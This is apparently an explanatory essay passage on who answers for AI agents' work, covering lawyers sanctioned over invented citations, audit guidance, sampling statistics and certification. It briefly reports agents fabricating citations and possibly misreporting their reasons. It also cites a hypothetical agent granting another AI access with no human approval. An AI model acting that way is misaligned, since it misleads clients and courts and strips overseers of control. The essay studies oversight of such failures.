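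Signing off on an agent's work differs from signing off on a junior colleague's. A junior accountant who invents a figure risks their career and has to answer questions about it. The threat of sanctions works only on the people who work with an agent, because the agent itself has no licence to lose. If asked to explain a figure, the agent may also give a wrong account of its reasons.

### Lawyers

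Courts have tested more often than other bodies whether professionals checked the work they signed. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, fined two immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, and suspended them for six months. Their firm employed unlicensed law graduates to write legal arguments and find supporting cases. It banned generative AI and told the writers to check their citations, but no licensed lawyer read the cited cases. The opening brief cited two cases that don't exist and attributed quotations to two real cases that don't contain them.

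The court held that the lawyers broke the rules by signing and filing the brief, not by using AI. The breach would have been the same if a person had made up the cases. The court could therefore hold the lawyers responsible without reconstructing how anyone had drafted the brief, even though they conceded only that AI was the "probable" source. Much of the penalty was for blaming typing errors afterward and for Rounds's repeated denials at the hearing that anyone had used AI. The court wrote that an honest disclosure and an apology might have earned a lighter sanction.

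A suspension can follow a lawyer into other courts. The Board of Immigration Appeals barred Mike Singh Sethi from the immigration courts for the same six months (*Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, 2026). Sethi had argued that a duty to verify or disclose would be enough. Other tribunals have also been strict. In June a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had filed invented citations, according to the law firm Steptoe. A UK tribunal banned a foreign lawyer for repeatedly failing to verify AI-assisted submissions (Dino, 2026, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*). The Law Society Tribunal has issued what may be the first Canadian suspension partly over AI use (Mach, 2026, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied*).

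It is hard to tell whether these penalties deter anyone. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 US federal cases in the first quarter of 2026, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers filed in that time, and courts may simply be looking harder. The counted cases also mostly involve errors that are easy to prove, such as citing an invented case, which a search will not find. The Ninth Circuit considers it potentially more dangerous to cite a real case for something it doesn't support. A reader has to study the case to notice the error, and may then mistake it for weak reasoning. Even invented cases can go unchallenged, as they did in the government's answer to Sethi's brief.

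A sanction doesn't necessarily repair the damage either. Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer, Arleesha Wilson, on 24 November 2026 for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other misconduct, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). When a federal court asked for copies of the four cases, Wilson sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. Wilson owes more than $647,000 in judgments, mostly to former clients in an unrelated roofing dispute, and by March had paid none of the court-ordered penalties.

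Professional bodies have begun to write rules specifically for agents. Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers must not let an agent file documents or communicate with a court on its own. They also must not let it send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review, which would cover a law firm's version of the customer email. Lawyers must supervise an agent more closely as its autonomy increases, and professional judgement must remain theirs. The last requirement is the hardest to enforce, because an agent that decides which issues to research first has already shaped the argument by the time a lawyer reads it.

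US lawyers must supervise non-lawyers who assist them, but when the assistant is an AI agent, it isn't obvious whom they are supervising. One article in the National Law Review treats the agent much like a first-year associate. An Oregon bar opinion on agents that interview prospective clients has the lawyer supervise the company that provides the agent, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). Oregon's approach is more practical, because a lawyer can demand logs and notice of updates from a company, and can cancel its contract. But even close supervision of the company won't reveal what its agent promised a particular client, so the lawyer also has to read the transcript.

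### Engineers and doctors

The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to sign plans prepared outside their direction and control. An engineer who gets a beam design from an agent can recalculate the heaviest load by hand or with other software, without knowing how the agent arrived at the design. This is a strong check on the calculation, but it can easily miss a load that the agent left out, because the engineer recalculates only the loads the agent considered.

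In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with the help of AI. How well a doctor can check an agent's work depends on what else the doctor knows. When an agent writes a note of a consultation, the doctor who signs it was in the room and can compare it with memory, preferably soon afterwards. If the agent instead summarizes a 400-page medical history, the doctor wasn't present for most of the events and has to check the original for anything that affects treatment.

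### Accountants and internal auditors

A financial auditor needs "sufficient appropriate" evidence, meaning enough evidence, of good enough quality, to support an opinion on the accounts as a whole. In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, published guidance on using agents to gather it. The FRC describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*. Under its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible for the quality of an audit. Eight audit firms sat on the working group that developed the guidance, which probably made it more practical, but firms also have an interest in rules they can easily meet.

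The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) does not require a person to check everything an agent produces. A firm can combine careful design, testing before release, staff training and human review, and more of one may justify less of another. In one invented example, a tool summarises board minutes, and the auditor must still read the minutes. In another, a tool scores contracts for risk, and nobody has to check each score. The auditor examines the high-scoring contracts and relies for the rest largely on how the tool performed in testing.

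The contract tool moves much of the checking from the audit team to colleagues who tested the software months earlier. This can be reasonable, since specialists may test a tool better than a busy auditor. But it changes what makes a reviewer competent. The FRC wants reviewers who can recognise likely faults and, where necessary, form their own view to compare with the tool's output. It mentions that human expertise may erode over time, but its guidance does not cover that risk.

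The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) suggests that the audit file include the version of the tool and model, the data and prompts the team entered, any changes to the settings, and why the team considered the tool suitable. The firm can keep other material centrally. If it bought the tool, it may be unable to get the full development history and may have to rely on someone else's assurance. A version number and a prompt identify the agent but not the steps it took, so a later reviewer would also need its log.

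The United States has been slower. Christina Ho, a member of the US audit board, the PCAOB, admitted in November 2025 that it had fallen behind on technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). But one new US rule could help with agents' records. It applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to Audit Evidence amendments*. Under the rule, when a company gives an auditor electronic information that it got from an outside source, the auditor should evaluate whether the information is reliable, including by finding out where it came from (PCAOB, 2025). If the company with the email agent handed over its email provider's list of sent messages, the auditor could not simply assume that the list was genuine.

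Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine. IIA-Australia, their professional institute, argues in *Evolving Internal Audit Methodology in the Age of AI* that methods designed for manual, predictable work fit AI-assisted auditing poorly. Agents can also undermine the controls that internal auditors test. Many controls depend on one person requesting access and another approving it. In an article for ISACA, Samanta describes a hypothetical agent that gives another AI assistant access to a knowledge system because the assistant's task seems to need it, without any person requesting or approving the access.

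### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the email agent's messages at random and finds no errors. If a share p of all the emails contain an error, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the sample size. If the agent sends 100,000 emails a year, however, a rate just under 1% still means almost 1,000 bad ones.

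The average can also hide a cluster of errors. Suppose the agent mishandles every email to joint account holders, who receive 0.5% of all emails. A random sample of 300 emails has a 22% chance of including none of them. The auditor's statement that the error rate is below 1% would be correct, but the rate for joint account holders would be 100%.

When errors cluster, the limit is higher if the auditor picks whole batches instead of single emails. Suppose the 300 emails come from 30 days, ten from each, and errors on the same day have a correlation of 0.5. By the pollsters' formula for correlated opinions, each day's ten emails count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent ones. The whole sample counts as about 55 independent emails, and the limit rises to roughly 5%.

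The error rate is a poor guide to the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose one payment in 10,000 goes to a fraudster and costs £1 million. The average loss is £100 per payment, but a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including a fraudulent one. The auditor would need to check about 30,000 payments and find no fraud to conclude that the rate is below one in 10,000. Requiring a second person to approve large payments would probably protect the company better than sampling.

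The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor recognises only a share d of them, a clean sample limits p × d instead of p. With d at 39%, the share of hidden defects that programmers fixed in the coding experiment, the upper limit on p rises from 1% to about 2.6%. With d at 10%, it rises to 10%. An auditor who can't recognise the errors at all will get a clean sample however common they are.

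Software can read every email instead of a sample, which a vendor-branded paper on the Chartered IIA website presents as one of AI's advantages. But the FRC warns that the evidence about each item may be less conclusive than in traditional testing. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 emails contain an error, and the software flags 80% of these and 2% of the others. A person then has to read 2,390 flagged emails, 400 of which contain an error. The software misses the other 100 emails with errors, and a random sample of 300 from the 97,610 it passed has only a 26% chance of including any of them.

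The FRC's 2025 guidance gives an invented example of how an auditor might find such misses. A tool flags some accounting entries because their values are unusual for their descriptions. The auditors find that the values are correct, but instead of just clearing the entries, they ask why the tool flagged them. They realise that the similar entries the tool did not flag may be the odd ones. They check those and discover that someone recorded the descriptions incorrectly.

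### What a certificate covers

A company that buys an agent can't do all this testing itself, so it may look for a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. A certified organisation must assess its AI's risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what it finds. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for an agent.

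ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the bodies that issue these certificates and adds requirements for AI to the general rules for certifying management systems, including rules on auditors' competence and impartiality. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that its impartiality rules cover who controls the auditor, but not whether the auditor's AI shares components with the agent. The company being certified normally pays the certifier, so the certifier can get at most grade 2 for control on their scale.

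AIUC-1 is aimed at agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. It covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It calls for policies and logs, and for outside testers who try to manipulate the agent, get harmful or invented answers from it, and make it misuse its tools. These tests come closer to the failure in the email case, but they have the same limits as sampling. If 1,000 attempts produce no leak, the testers can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 0.3% for attempts of that kind, but they learn much less about kinds of requests they didn't try.

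If a single run harms someone, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that the company had procedures, and an AIUC-1 certificate is evidence that the agent met the standard when its testers examined it. Neither is evidence that anyone approved the email at 09:07. The certificate may not cover that agent, or the vendor may have changed the model since. It can still help the harmed person, because a regulator or court can ask for the documents the company had to keep for it, and bodies that certify management systems must have a complaints procedure. A certifier can withdraw a certificate but can't award compensation.

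### Does the signer only absorb the blame?

A professional who signs work without being able to inspect it adds no real check, and critics object that the signature then only supplies someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The professional risks a licence while the employer keeps the savings from using an agent. Hron (2026), in *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable*, describes the same mismatch, in which the system does more of the work but the human remains responsible. Hron recommends step-by-step logs and lasting records of sources. Hron is the chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, and such companies could supply these logs and records.

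The Ninth Circuit case doesn't support the objection, because anyone with access to a legal database could have looked up the two invented cases in minutes, and the lawyers' process didn't have a licensed lawyer do so. A Delaware case supports it better. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. Courts can apparently be lenient with a signer who had little chance to check. But the judge still found that the third lawyer had broken the rules, and that lawyer could have refused to sign.

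The objection is stronger for the FRC's contract tool. The partner is still fully responsible for the audit but relies on colleagues' tests of a tool whose model probably came from another company. Four remedies could give signers in this position more control.

The first is the authority to withhold a signature. This must include protection from an employer who would ask a colleague to sign instead. The professional also needs enough information to tell good work from bad, since without it they have no basis for refusing.

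Guaranteed access to records would supply some of that information. A firm's contract with a vendor can give the signer the right to see every tool call, retry and approval. The firm has to negotiate this before it buys the agent, since the vendor has little reason to agree afterwards. The signer also needs enough time to read, which requires a limit on volume. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and a lawyer needs 15 minutes to read each one. Checking the citations takes five hours, so the lawyer can check eight briefs in a 40-hour week. If an agent drafts 100 briefs a week and the lawyer signs them all, the lawyer has 72 seconds for each case. Firms will probably resist a limit of eight briefs a week because it would remove much of the agent's commercial advantage.

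Reviewers can save time by redoing only the steps that most affect the result, without looking at the agent's answers. For the customer email, the reviewer could use the customer's record to decide what the email may disclose before reading the draft. If the chosen steps account for 70% of harmful errors and the reviewer catches 90% of those, the review catches 63% of all harmful errors. This figure depends on choosing the right steps, which again requires professional competence.

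Some firms will refuse to pay for any of this. When a client's records are inadequate, accountants can issue a disclaimer of opinion, a formal statement that they could not obtain enough evidence to reach a conclusion. A professional who can't inspect an agent's work could do the same, or sign only for the parts they checked. People relying on the signature would then know which parts nobody had reviewed.
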